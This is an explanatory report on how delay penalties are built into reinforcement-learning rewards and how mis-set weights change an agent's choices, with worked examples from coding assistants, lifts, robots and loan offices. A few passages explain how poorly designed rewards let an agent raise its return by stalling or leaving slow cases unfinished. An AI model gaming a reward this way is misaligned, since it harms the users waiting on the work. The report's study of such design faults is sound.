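# Time costs in reward functions: how delay penalties are encoded and what mis-set weights do to an agent's behaviour

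## What a reward with a time cost contains

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever produces a higher total. A time cost is any part of the reward that gets worse as time passes. Designers include one because most useful work loses value with delay. For example, a traffic signal that holds a queue for ten minutes eventually lets every car through, but it has still done its job badly. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder than deciding to include one, because the size determines how much delay a finished piece of work can justify, and few people could state that figure offhand.

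### One repair, step by step

A software assistant that repairs faults is an example of an agent, a program that learns and acts. Suppose a developer reports that a billing page has stopped loading, and she can't finish her own task until it works again. At each step, the assistant can read a file, run a test, change a line of code, ask the developer a question, hand over a repair or give up. Its policy is its rule for choosing among these actions in each situation. Part of that rule could be "After two failed tests, ask the developer", though in practice the policy is usually stored in the numerical settings of a neural network, and nobody can read it as a list.

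After every action the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. Suppose each step lasts a minute, each minute subtracts 1 point, and a working repair adds 50. A run, usually called an episode, starts when the fault is reported and ends at one of four exits: a working repair, a broken one, giving up, or reaching a two-hour limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, so a repair that takes 30 minutes has a return of 50 − 30 = 20. Training pushes the agent towards policies with a higher average return over many runs, and an optimal policy has the highest possible average return.

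Designers often add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At 0.99 per step, a 50-point repair thirty steps away counts for about 37 points now. Discounting therefore penalises delay even when the reward has no per-minute penalty. The calculations below use a discount factor of 1, so later rewards keep their full value.

### The general form

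For a whole run, a reward with a time cost adds up to something like this:

return = V − a × T − b × W − c × D

- V is the value of what the agent delivers, here a billing page that loads. The developer gains it, and so do the customers who want to pay.
- T is the elapsed time from the start of the run to its end. Everyone who needs the result bears it, and so does whoever pays for the computer in the meantime.
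- W is the waiting of others: the minutes that people spend idle because of the agent, added up person by person. Three colleagues who sit stuck for ten minutes make 30.
- D is discomfort, which covers whatever people suffer other than lost time. For the assistant it might be the number of interruptions; for a heating controller it would be a cold room, and for a car a jerky ride.

The weights a, b and c are the points the agent loses per minute of elapsed time, per idle person-minute and per interruption. The agent receives rewards step by step, so the designer has to divide these totals among the steps. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises finding a per-step version of each outcome that sums to its total over the run. This is easy for elapsed time, since counting 1 for each minute gives the total number of minutes. V usually arrives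 all at once at the end.

*PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed a formula of this shape for comparing spoken dialogue systems. It addressed a problem left by Danieli and Gerbino, who compared two spoken services for train times in the 1990s. One service checked what it had heard with explicit questions before going on. The other included its guess in the next question and left the user to object. The first service succeeded more often, but its conversations ran about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way of saying whether the extra success was worth the extra length. *PARADISE* combined success and length in a single score, which is a weight times task success minus a weighted sum of costs. The costs could include elapsed time, the number of turns, or the number of utterances used to clear up misunderstandings, and the weights were to come from users' satisfaction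 ratings. The paper illustrated the score with invented data and did not train an agent on it.

Walker and colleagues also point out in a footnote that plain addition is an assumption. It means that a minute of delay lowers the reward by the same amount whether the repair works or fails, and that the hundredth minute lowers it no more than the first. Neither is obviously true for a developer with a noon deadline. Walker and colleagues allow that data on real users might show a need for extra terms in which one factor changes the effect of another. Knox would still start with the simple sum, and he advises designers to "stubbornly try to make it work" before using anything more elaborate.

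In a real task, each letter stands for several quantities. For a self-driving car, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, fuel, vehicle wear and the passengers' experience, along with effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. They argue that the weight each group's interests deserve will differ between vehicles, and even between regions for the same car. Because the weights reflect a decision about whose time and comfort count, and how much, there is unlikely to be one correct set for driving, or for repairing software.

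### Delay, waiting and discomfort

Delay means that the task finishes later, waiting means that a person is idle in the meantime, and discomfort means that something bothers a person. Although people conflate the three in everyday speech, a reward has to distinguish them because an agent can reduce one by increasing another.

A repair that runs overnight may involve nine hours of delay but no waiting, because the developer is asleep. Waiting can also increase while delay falls. If the assistant takes over the team's only test machine, its repair finishes sooner, but four colleagues have to wait with nothing to do. A reward that penalised only the delay T would be higher as a result.

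Asking the developer a question involves every term in the reward. Suppose the assistant can either trace the fault alone in 30 minutes while she gets on with other work, or ask her which version of the program she was using. Her answer cuts the repair to 12 minutes, but asking interrupts her and leaves her idle for 4 minutes while the assistant checks her reply. The weights are 1 point per minute elapsed, 2 per idle minute and 5 per interruption. Working alone gives 50 − 30 = 20, and asking gives 50 − 12 − 8 − 5 = 25, only 5 points more.

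Designers of real coding assistants face this choice. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a fairly small language model (8 billion parameters) that writes clarifying questions for software tasks. It matched GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 general-purpose model, while asking 41% fewer questions. Its training rested on two properties of a good question: the missing information affects whether the task succeeds, and the user can supply it. Both fit the formula. An irrelevant question adds nothing to V and saves no time, and a question the developer cannot answer interrupts her, and perhaps adds idle minutes, with no benefit. The study covered only a single round of questions, so it cannot show how the burden grows when an assistant comes back a fourth or fifth time.

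### Why only the proportions count

Doubling every number in the example, including the 50 points for the repair, raises the return from working alone to 40 and the return from asking to 50, so asking still has the higher return. Multiplying by any other positive constant would also preserve the ranking of policies, and therefore the optimal policy, because every run's return and every policy's average return change by the same factor. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this operation positive linear scaling and prove that it preserves both the order of runs by return and the order of gambles over runs by average return.

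If the penalty for an interruption rises from 5 to 15 and the other numbers keep their original values, asking returns 15 and working alone still returns 20, so the best policy changes from asking to working alone. An agent that learns from this reward will search the code for half an hour when one short question would have saved 18 minutes. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the developer minds interruptions.

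A weight therefore has meaning only relative to another weight. The ratio between the two is an exchange rate, which sets how much of one good the agent will give up for a unit of the other. A weight's size also depends on its units, since 1 point per minute and one sixtieth of a point per second are the same charge. Walker and colleagues had some costs in seconds and others in utterances, so they rescaled each measure by how much it typically varies to make the sizes of the weights comparable.

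Adding a constant to the reward at every step, unlike multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can change which policies are optimal. Knox notes that it preserves the optimal policies if all possible runs from a given situation have the same length, which is not the case in typical tasks that end on success or failure. A time cost works because the assistant can shorten its run, and a penalty of 1 per minute gives it a reason to do so.

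The rule about multiplication holds for optimal policies, but a designer may well meet agents that keep some randomness in their choices. Skalse and colleagues treat two standard types. The Boltzmann-rational agent picks better actions more often according to how much better they are, and the other type maximises return plus a bonus for varied behaviour. For both, the overall scale of the reward changes the policy. Suppose the assistant's decision to ask is a single choice between options 5 points apart, and the setting that governs its sensitivity to such gaps is 0.1. It then takes the better option about 62% of the time. If the whole reward is doubled and that setting stays the same, the figure rises to about 73%. The exchange rates are the same in both cases, but the second agent acts on them more consistently.

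Clipping, which some training programs use to cut off any reward beyond a fixed bound, can do more damage. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 shrinks the collision penalty to the same size as the reward for arriving, even though the designer's formula has not changed.

### Three faults that look alike

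The true objective is what the designer or the users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the formula used in training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built faulty rewards on purpose to see how agents would respond to them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, their paper, sorts the gaps between the true objective and the proxy into three kinds. It explains them with a traffic example in which the true objective combines commute time with acceleration, which is included because it affects carbon emissions.

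Misweighting occurs when a proxy reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions. A misweighted traffic reward might penalize acceleration too little. A misweighted reward for the assistant might subtract 1 point per interruption when developers would have subtracted 5.

A proxy can also measure the wrong quantity, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification. For example, a reward might use average speed in place of commute time. The two are usually correlated, but not always. Similarly, a designer might penalise the minutes until the assistant's first reply, when the developer cares about the minutes until the page loads.

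The last kind of error is one of scope, where the reward measures the right quantity over too small a domain. A city that monitors traffic only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets. A reward has the same problem if it counts the idle minutes of the developer who reported the fault but ignores colleagues queuing for the test machine.

The rest of this report covers misweighting. The other two problems are easily mistaken for it because designers often hear the same complaint, that people are waiting too long. If the clock stops at the first reply, the obvious response of raising the delay penalty produces quicker acknowledgements but not quicker repairs.

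One way to tell whether the measurement or the weights are at fault is to compare two runs that users would clearly rank, and check whether any choice of weights would rank them the same way. For example, the assistant might reply after ten seconds in both runs, with everything else that the reward measures also equal, while the page is back after ten minutes in one and after an hour in the other. The proxy gives both runs the same return whatever the weights are, so the fault lies in the measurement. If some choice of weights does rank the runs as users would, the weights are more likely to be at fault.

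Leaving a term out gives the same return as setting its weight to zero, so one could call an omission the extreme case of misweighting. However, Pan and colleagues classify one such omission, an epidemic-control reward with no term for political cost, as ontological. Knox and colleagues treat missing attributes as a separate warning sign and propose adding the attribute. Separating omission from misweighting is more useful to a designer, since adjusting the existing weights cannot add a missing term.

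Knox says that reward design has no best practices yet and offers only a rough procedure. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them with adjustable weights, tunes the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer does, and then evaluates the result. The order is much the same for a reward with a time cost. The designer chooses how time enters the reward, sets the weights, checks them before training, watches what the agent does and corrects any mistakes. Knox adds that any step may require going back to an earlier one. For example, a designer who discovers while watching the agent that the clock stopped at the first reply has to go back to choosing how time enters the reward.

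## Choosing how time enters the reward

The general formula subtracts a × T, but a designer could instead reduce the value of the result as time passes, set a deadline, or penalise each minute more than the last. The choice hardly matters for a job of known length, because the designer can usually pick weights that give the same return under any of these methods. It matters more when the length is uncertain, as it nearly always is for a repair.

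Suppose the coding assistant can fix the billing page in two ways. Rewriting the faulty module takes exactly 100 minutes. A quick patch has an even chance of fixing the page in 10 minutes. If the patch fails, the assistant has to undo it and start again, and the repair takes 190 minutes in total. Both approaches average 100 minutes. The table gives their average returns under six rewards, with the finished repair worth 100 points and T measured in minutes.

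| Form | Return | Rewrite (100 min) | Patch (10 or 190 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | 100 − 0.5 × T | 50 | 50 |
| Discounting | 0.99^T × 100 | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| Deadline at 120 min | 100 if T ≤ 120, otherwise 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Deadline at 60 min | 100 if T ≤ 60, otherwise 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Lateness after 60 min | 100 − 0.5 × minutes late | 80 | 67.5 |
| Squared time | 100 − 0.005 × T² | 50 | 9.5 |

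Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since the penalties differ in size.

### A fixed charge per minute

With G for the value of the finished task and c for the charge per minute, the step penalty gives

return = G − c × T

The per-minute penalty c can represent the value of whatever else the developer might have done with that minute. If c is 0.5 points, a repair worth 100 points breaks even at 200 minutes.

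The average return depends only on the average finishing time, so the rewrite and the patch tie. Economists would call this agent risk-neutral about time. Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, their survey of planning objectives, that people are typically not risk-neutral about one-off, high-stakes decisions. An assistant that handles thousands of small repairs can reasonably be risk-neutral, because good and bad luck average out.

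A step penalty also simplifies the assistant's decisions. Forty minutes into a repair, it has lost 20 points whatever it does next, so its best action depends on the state of the code, not on how much time has passed.

### Discounting

Without any explicit charge, a discount factor γ gives

return = γ^T × G

With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the value of the repair halves every 69 minutes. The first minute of delay removes 1 point out of 100, while the minute after the hundredth removes about 0.37. Long delays therefore lower the reward only a little more than moderate ones, and finishing very early raises it a lot. This is why the patch scores highest in the table. It would even outscore a rewrite certain to take 65 minutes, although the patch takes 35 minutes longer on average.

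Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, interpret discounting as a model of agents that are "optimistic in the face of uncertainty". They were interested in robots that work near traps, such as a staircase that a robot can fall down and not get back up. For example, a route past the stairs might take 20 steps and carry a 10% chance of a fall, while a safe corridor takes 60 steps. With a goal worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the route past the stairs scores 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.74 and the corridor scores 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the robot chooses the route past the stairs.

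Replacing the goal reward with a penalty of 1 per step does not help as long as the discount factor stays. A robot stuck at the bottom is penalised for ever, but discounting shrinks the later penalties so much that the total is only 100. The average total is then about 26 for the stairs and 45 for the corridor, so the robot still prefers the stairs. Without discounting, the stuck robot's total penalty grows without limit, and any chance of a fall outweighs the time saved. Koenig and Liu prove that, if some plan is certain to reach the goal, the best plan under an undiscounted step penalty is certain to reach it too. With discounting, neither the goal reward nor the step penalty guarantees this. Their Selective State-Deletion method removes the problem from standard planning programs.

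The protection depends on the time penalties continuing after the robot falls. If the run ends at the fall, the penalties stop too, and an undiscounted total makes the stairs seem to carry little penalty.

Discounting is sometimes appropriate, though. The discount factor can represent the chance that an opportunity will still be available after another step. If each customer who wants to pay has a 1% chance per minute of leaving for good, 0.99^T is the chance that she is still there when the page loads T minutes later. In that case the patch keeps more customers on average, so the agent is right to gamble on it.

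### Deadlines and lateness

A strict deadline d gives

return = G if T ≤ d, otherwise 0

Koenig and colleagues give the example of a lunar rover that must reach a scientific target before its energy runs out. The rover gets no extra reward for arriving with energy left over, and none at all if it arrives too late.

Under a deadline reward, the agent's attitude to risk depends on how much time it has. With a deadline at 120 minutes, the assistant prefers the rewrite, which is sure to finish in time, but with a deadline at 60 minutes it prefers the patch, because only the patch has any chance. For the same reason, an agent that is running late will take an option that is unlikely to work. An agent that has already missed the deadline has no reason to finish at all. Few developers would want that, since a page that loads at minute 61 still works.

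Charging for lateness softens the edge:

return = G − k × max(0, T − d)

Each minute past the deadline reduces the reward by a fixed amount, k. Before the deadline the agent has slack, which it might use to run another test. Near the deadline it avoids risk, because finishing late lowers the reward and finishing early doesn't raise it.

Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021), in *Optimal to-do list gamification*, use a curved lateness penalty. Their method awards points for the tasks on a person's to-do list so that the points reflect each task's long-term value. A goal is worth

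R × 1 / (1 + ψ × L)

where R is its value on time, L is the total time by which its tasks missed their deadlines, and ψ (psi) sets how fast the value falls. If ψ is 0.1 per hour, a goal keeps half its value at 10 hours late and a third at 20. The value never reaches zero, so a late goal is always worth something.

The curve flattens as lateness grows, so it encourages an agent to gamble once a goal is going to be late. Finishing 10 hours late for certain leaves 50% of the value, while an even chance of finishing on time or 20 hours late leaves 67% on average.

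Stojcheski and colleagues save computing time by doing the tasks within a goal in order of deadline, which they say minimises the total penalty. This works when every deadline can be met, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a report takes 10 hours and is due at hour 5, and an email takes 1 hour and is due at hour 6. In deadline order, each finishes 5 hours late, so L is 10 and the goal keeps 50% of its value. If the email goes first, it is on time and the report is 6 hours late, so the goal keeps 62.5%.

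### Squared waiting

Squaring the time makes long waits disproportionately expensive:

return = G − k × T²

This penalty strongly discourages gambling. In the table, the agent loses 180.5 points if the patch takes 190 minutes, and it saves far too few points in the 10-minute outcome to compensate.

When several people are waiting, squaring each person's wait also spreads the waiting more evenly. If one passenger waits 10 seconds for a lift and another waits 50, the squares add up to 2,600. If both wait 35 seconds, the squares add up to 2,450. A dispatcher trained to minimise squared waits will therefore choose the second outcome, even though the total wait is 10 seconds longer.

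Crites and Barto (1995), in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building on a cost of this kind. Each lift had its own learning agent, and all four received the same reward. Together they outperformed the best hand-written dispatching rules that Crites and Barto knew of. A 1998 journal article by the same pair, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports the same finding. The comparison covers the whole system, including the learning method, so it does not isolate the effect of squaring.

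The way a designer spreads a squared penalty over time also matters. At each instant, Crites and Barto's formula squares how long each waiting passenger has waited so far and adds up the results. Integrated over a wait of W seconds, without discounting, this gives a penalty of W³/3 per passenger. A 60-second wait is therefore penalised eight times as heavily as a 30-second wait, instead of the four times that a penalty of W² would give. A designer who wants a total of W² can use a rate of 2w per second, where w is the passenger's wait so far.

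A simulator can calculate this because it has every passenger's arrival time. In a real lobby, the call button registers the first passenger, but the system usually has no record of those who arrive while she waits.

### What the agent needs to know about the clock

If the penalty grows with the square of elapsed time, taking ten more minutes lowers the reward by 0.5 points at the start of a repair and by 10.5 points after the first 100 minutes. The agent may therefore need to act differently at those two times even if the code is in the same state. Deadlines also make the right action depend on elapsed time. In both cases, the designer has to include elapsed time in the agent's observations.

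Koenig and colleagues explain that an agent's best choice usually depends on how much time it has already spent. Linear and exponential penalties are the only exceptions. Under a linear penalty, the time already spent adds the same amount to every option. Under an exponential one, it multiplies every option by the same factor, because γ^(t + T) = γ^t × γ^T, where t is the time already spent and T is the time still to come. The agent can therefore ignore t in both cases. This may help explain why step penalties and discounting are so common, but it has little to do with whether they match what users want.

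The curve has to apply to the total time, but it is easy to apply it to each step separately by mistake. One squared is one, so squaring a hundred one-minute charges and adding them up gives 100, the same as the linear penalty.

### Actions of unequal length

So far each step has lasted a minute, but in practice the assistant might read a file in a second and then run tests for half an hour. If the reward subtracts 1 point per action, both actions receive the same penalty. Researchers handle this with a semi-Markov decision process, a model in which an action can last any length of time and both the penalty and the discount depend on its duration.

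Let β be the rate of discounting per minute, so that a reward τ (tau) minutes away counts for e^(−βτ) of its full value. A charge of c per minute, added up continuously over an action that lasts τ minutes, comes to

c × (1 − e^(−βτ)) / β

With c at 1 and β at 0.01, a 30-minute test run loses the agent 25.9 points. Everything after the run counts for e^(−0.3), or 74%, of what it would be worth now. As β approaches zero, the penalty approaches the ordinary c × τ. Splitting the run into three 10-minute parts leaves the total penalty at 25.9, so the agent gains nothing by dividing its work differently.

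Stojcheski and colleagues use the same charge in whole time units. The charge for a task of length τ is λ × (1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)), where λ (lambda) is the cost per unit of a person's time and effort. In their example, a goal with tasks of length 1, 2 and 3 has the same total charge in either order. If no task has a deadline, the program can check one order and ignore the rest. They also multiply people's time estimates by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take.

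Discounting once per action is a worse error than subtracting a fixed penalty once per action, because it is harder to spot. Suppose an agent can finish a repair with ten one-minute actions or a single 30-minute action. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, the repair keeps 90% of its value if the agent takes the ten short actions and 99% if it takes the single long one, so the agent will choose the option that takes 20 minutes longer.

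### A step penalty and a discount factor together

Many rewards use both. The agent then receives G after T steps and pays c at each step along the way, all discounted:

return = γ^T × G − c × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1))

The sum in brackets equals (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ). Writing K for c / (1 − γ), which is the total cost of paying c for ever, gives

return = γ^T × G − K × (1 − γ^T) = γ^T × (G + K) − K

The finishing time T appears only in γ^T. Changing the step penalty c changes the positive number that multiplies γ^T and the constant subtracted from the product, so it does not affect the ranking of policies if reaching the goal is the only way an episode can end. This also holds for averages over uncertain finishing times and for runs that never finish, where γ^T is zero.

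For example, if G is 100 and γ is 0.99, finishing in 20 steps with no step penalty returns 82, and finishing in 100 returns 37. With a penalty of 1, the returns are 64 and −27. With a penalty of 10, they are about −100 and −597. In all three cases, finishing faster returns more, and the patch from the table beats the rewrite. A designer who dislikes the agent's gambling therefore cannot stop it by raising c. Even giving the agent a small bonus per step, under 1 point in this example, would not change the ranking.

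The step penalty starts to matter when the agent has another way to end the run. If it can give up at once for a return of 0, finishing is worthwhile only when γ^T × (G + K) exceeds K. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent should take on any job of up to 238 steps. The limit falls to 68 steps with a penalty of 1, and to 9 with a penalty of 10. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 would put the break-even point at 100 steps.

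Stojcheski and colleagues' method for gamifying to-do lists has an exit of this kind, a "slack-off" action that stands for doing something enjoyable instead and gives a small positive reward from then on. Their cost of effort λ therefore affects which goals are worth pursuing. They set the value of slacking off arbitrarily and leave it to later work to find out how much people value their leisure, so the point at which their method drops a goal is also arbitrary.

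### Which form is easier to learn from

Two rewards can have the same best policy, yet an agent may take far longer to find it with one than with the other. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied this for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return from every action in every situation. They compared a goal-reward form, which gives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that, with an action-penalty form, which gives −1 for every action until the agent arrives.

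If all estimates start at zero, the goal-reward form makes every action look equally good until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. In a corridor of 20 positions where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, a random walker needs about two million steps on average to get through.

Under the action-penalty form, each action the agent tries gets a negative estimate while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers untried actions and explores systematically. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) summarises a result that Koenig and Simmons first reached in 1993. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of situations under the goal reward, but under the action penalty it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. For the corridor, that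 product is 800.

Earlier researchers had concluded that, without additions to the learning method, an agent with no prior knowledge needed exponential time on such problems. Koenig and Simmons showed that a penalty per action was enough to avoid this. Giving every untried action a high initial estimate also works, because a disappointing attempt lowers the estimate and the agent again moves on to something new. A step penalty can therefore help an agent learn even where, by the previous formula, it makes no difference to the best policy.

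*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* measures the action gap, which is how much better the best action is than the next best. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.95, the gap is 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the action penalty and 0.0509 for both combined. The formula γ^T × (G + K) − K explains these gaps. With c at 1, K is 20, so G + K is 1 for the goal reward, 20 for the penalty and 21 for both, and the gaps are in almost exactly those proportions.

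A larger gap is easier to detect when estimates are noisy. Multiplying the goal reward by 21 would produce the same gap, but the agent would still wander at random until its first success.

### Charging for waiting as it happens

The designer also has to decide when to penalise the agent for delay. For example, in an office that processes loan applications, each application, or case, passes through several activities, and the agent assigns employees to those activities. The office wants to minimise cycle time, the time from a case's arrival to its completion. The obvious reward penalises the agent for each case's cycle time when the case is complete.

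In *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale*, Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2025) found in early experiments that this reward did not work. They point out that most assignments produce no reward, and that the effect of an assignment shows up only long afterwards. By then the agent has made many others, so it is hard to tell which ones caused the delay.

Their solution is to penalise the agent continuously. Between one assignment and the next, the penalty is the number of cases in the system multiplied by the time that passes. The penalties add up to the total cycle time, because every hour a case spends in the system adds 1 to both totals. Suppose three cases arrive at hours 0, 1 and 2 and finish at hours 4, 3 and 6. Their cycle times are 4, 2 and 4 hours, which add up to 10. Hour by hour, the system holds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1 cases, which also add up to 10.

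This is the reasoning behind Little's law, which states that the average number of cases in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there. In the example, cases arrive at 0.5 per hour and stay for an average of 3.33 hours, so the office holds 1.67 cases on average. The agent cannot change the arrival rate, so keeping the number of cases in the office low is the same as keeping cycle times short.

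Lo Bianco and colleagues prove that the two totals match when the discount factor is 1 and cases still open at the end of the run are counted with their elapsed time. If the penalty applies only on completion, a case still open when the run stops adds no penalty, so the agent has a reason to leave slow cases unfinished.

Discounting adds to the problems of applying the time penalty only on completion. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a case that takes 100 hours incurs a discounted penalty of 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37. A case that takes 300 hours incurs a penalty of only about 15, because it is applied so much later. An agent could therefore improve its return by stalling. When the penalty is applied continuously, a longer case always incurs a larger total penalty, even with discounting.

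Lo Bianco and colleagues tested their agent in five simulations, four based on records from real organisations and one on synthetic data from Microsoft. They compared it with a simple rule that gives each activity to the employee who completes it fastest on average. Over seven simulated days, the agent cut average cycle time by roughly 6%, 11% and 4% in three simulations and made no significant difference in the other two. Over 28 days it had a clear advantage in only one, a Dutch lender's loan process, where the average fell from 8.6 to 6.9 hours.

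These comparisons test the whole system, which also included a new way of representing cases and employees to the agent. Lo Bianco and colleagues give no figures for the early experiments that gave rewards on completion. The proof that the totals match is solid, but it is still unclear how much giving rewards earlier helps.

### People with different discount factors

A reward that serves several people may have to combine different degrees of impatience. Suppose a benefit to customers loses 10% of its value per hour of delay, while a benefit to the maintenance team loses 1%. The designer wants the agent to maximise the total value to both groups, as judged at the start of the run.

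At some point the assistant has to choose between a quick fix worth 10 points to customers and a clean one worth 5 to the maintenance team. Measured from the start of the task, customer points are multiplied by 0.9 for each hour that passes and maintenance points by 0.99. If the choice comes up immediately, the quick fix scores higher, 10 to 5. If it comes up after ten hours, the quick fix is worth 10 × 0.9^10 = 3.5 and the clean fix 5 × 0.99^10 = 4.5, so the clean fix scores higher, even though the code may be in the same state both times.

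A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, cannot produce both choices with any single discount factor, because it makes the same action best every time the same situation comes up. To produce both, the reward has to depend on history.

However, the only history it needs is one extra number per group, which records how far that group's interests have been discounted so far. After ten hours the numbers are 0.35 for customers and 0.90 for the maintenance team, and the agent multiplies each group's points by its number before adding them. The designer could also give everyone the same discount factor and express the customers' urgency through a larger weight. That avoids tracking the extra numbers, but the agent would then choose the quick fix at hour ten as well.

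## Setting the weights: what a minute of waiting is worth

Whatever form the delay penalty takes, the designer has to choose its size. If the agent loses c points per minute, the value of c determines which of its options has the highest average return. When there are only a few options, the designer can work out by hand what each value of c would make the agent do.

Suppose the coding assistant earns 10 points for a working fix. It can make a quick attempt, carry out a thorough repair, ask the developer a question before it starts, or give up. Asking subtracts 2 points because it bothers the developer. If an attempt fails, the job ends without a fix.

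| Option | Minutes | Chance of a fix | Discomfort | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick try | 1 | 60% | 0 | 6 − c |
| Thorough repair | 5 | 90% | 0 | 9 − 5c |
| Ask first | 2 | 95% | 2 | 7.5 − 2c |
| Give up | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for waiting (c = 0), the thorough repair has the highest return. Each point added to c lowers its return by 5 and the return from asking by only 2, so asking overtakes it at c = 0.5, where 9 − 5c equals 7.5 − 2c. The quick try overtakes asking at c = 1.5, and giving up overtakes the quick try at c = 6.

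The designer therefore needs to know only the range c falls in, and users can help find it. For example, the designer could ask developers whether they would wait three extra minutes to avoid the question, if the fix would then work 90% of the time instead of 95%. If the right penalty for the interruption is 2 points, a developer who says yes has a c below 0.5.

The discomfort charge moves these boundaries. If d is the charge for one question, asking is best when c lies between (d − 0.5) / 3 and 3.5 − d. At d = 2, the range is 0.5 to 1.5. At d = 2.5, it shrinks to between 0.67 and 1, and at d = 2.75 the two ends meet. An agent trained with a discomfort charge above 2.75 will never ask, whatever the value of c.

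### What a wrong charge loses

Suppose the correct penalty for making the developer wait is 0.3 points per minute, but the designer trains the agent with a different penalty. The loss is the best available return minus the return from the option the agent picks, both calculated at 0.3.

| c used in training | What the agent does | True return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Thorough repair | 7.5 | 0 |
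| 0.5 to 1.5 | Ask first | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 to 6 | Quick try | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Above 6 | Give up | 0 | 7.5 |

The loss goes up in steps. Leaving out the time charge loses nothing, because the agent still chooses the thorough repair. A charge of 5.9 is almost twenty times too high, but it causes no more loss than a charge of 1.6. Raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 increases the loss from 1.8 to 7.5, because the agent stops attempting repairs.

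Under the wrong charge, the option the agent picks scores at least as well as the right one, so the loss can't exceed the error in c multiplied by the difference in minutes between the two options. Training with 0.51 instead of 0.3 is an error of 0.21, and asking takes 3 minutes less than the thorough repair, so the loss is at most 0.63, close to the actual loss of 0.6.

Small errors are therefore most dangerous when some option takes a very long time. Suppose the assistant could also search the whole code base, which takes 100 minutes and always produces a fix. With a penalty of 0.01 points per minute, the search is worth 9 points and the thorough repair 8.95, so the agent searches. If the penalty should have been 0.05, the search is worth 5 points and the thorough repair 8.75, so an error of 0.04 points per minute has lost 3.75 points.

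A designer who can't decide between several values of c can use their average, weighted by how likely each one is. This works because the return falls linearly as c rises, so the average return over the possible values equals the return at the average value. If 0.3 and 1.1 seem equally likely, the designer should train with 0.7, which will lead the agent to ask first.

### What else the agent could do with a minute

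So far c has come from outside the calculation. When the agent has other jobs waiting, part of the cost of a minute can come from the work that minute delays. Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out.

Suppose similar faults keep arriving, each one 10 minutes after the assistant finishes with the last, and waiting does no other harm. A thorough repair earns 9 points every 15 minutes, or 0.60 per minute. Asking earns 7.5 points every 12 minutes, or 0.625 per minute, and quick tries earn 6 points every 11 minutes, or about 0.55 per minute. Asking gives the highest long-run rate, so a minute of the assistant's time is worth 0.625 points.

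The designer can find that figure by repeated guessing. At a starting charge of 0, the thorough repair is the best option and earns 0.60 per minute. Raising the charge to that rate makes asking the best option, which earns 0.625 per minute. Asking is still best at a charge of 0.625, so the charge equals the rate the agent earns and the search ends.

A busier assistant should hurry more. When the gap between jobs is longer than 13 minutes, the thorough repair earns the most points per minute. Between 3 and 13 minutes asking earns the most, and below 3 minutes the quick try does. With no gap at all, the quick try earns 6 points per minute, against 3.75 for asking and 1.8 for the thorough repair. It earns the most despite failing 40% of the time, because there is always another fault to work on. This may be a bad result for the developers whose pages stay broken, which is a reason to add a separate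 penalty for failure if they have nowhere else to turn.

This way of valuing time comes from average-reward reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its reward per unit of time over an indefinitely long run. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on dopamine signals in the brain, defines this rate as the limit of the average reward over n steps as n grows. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the limit doesn't depend on where it starts.

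In *Tonic dopamine* (2006), Niv, Daw and colleagues used the idea to explain how fast animals act. Their simulated rat sits in a box with a lever that releases food. At each decision it chooses an action, such as pressing the lever or grooming, and how long to take over it. Acting quickly takes more effort, but acting slowly delays whatever the rat does next. An action that lasts τ seconds therefore forgoes τ × R of reward, where R is the average reward per second. Niv and colleagues call this loss "the cost of sloth".

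In the model, the effort cost of speed is k / τ, where k depends on the action. If the duration doesn't affect what the action earns, the rat should minimise k / τ + R × τ. The best duration is √(k / R), so a rat should act twice as fast in a setting where R is four times as high. This also explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including grooming, which brings them no food. Hunger makes food worth more, which raises R, so the rat loses more reward for each second it spends on any action.

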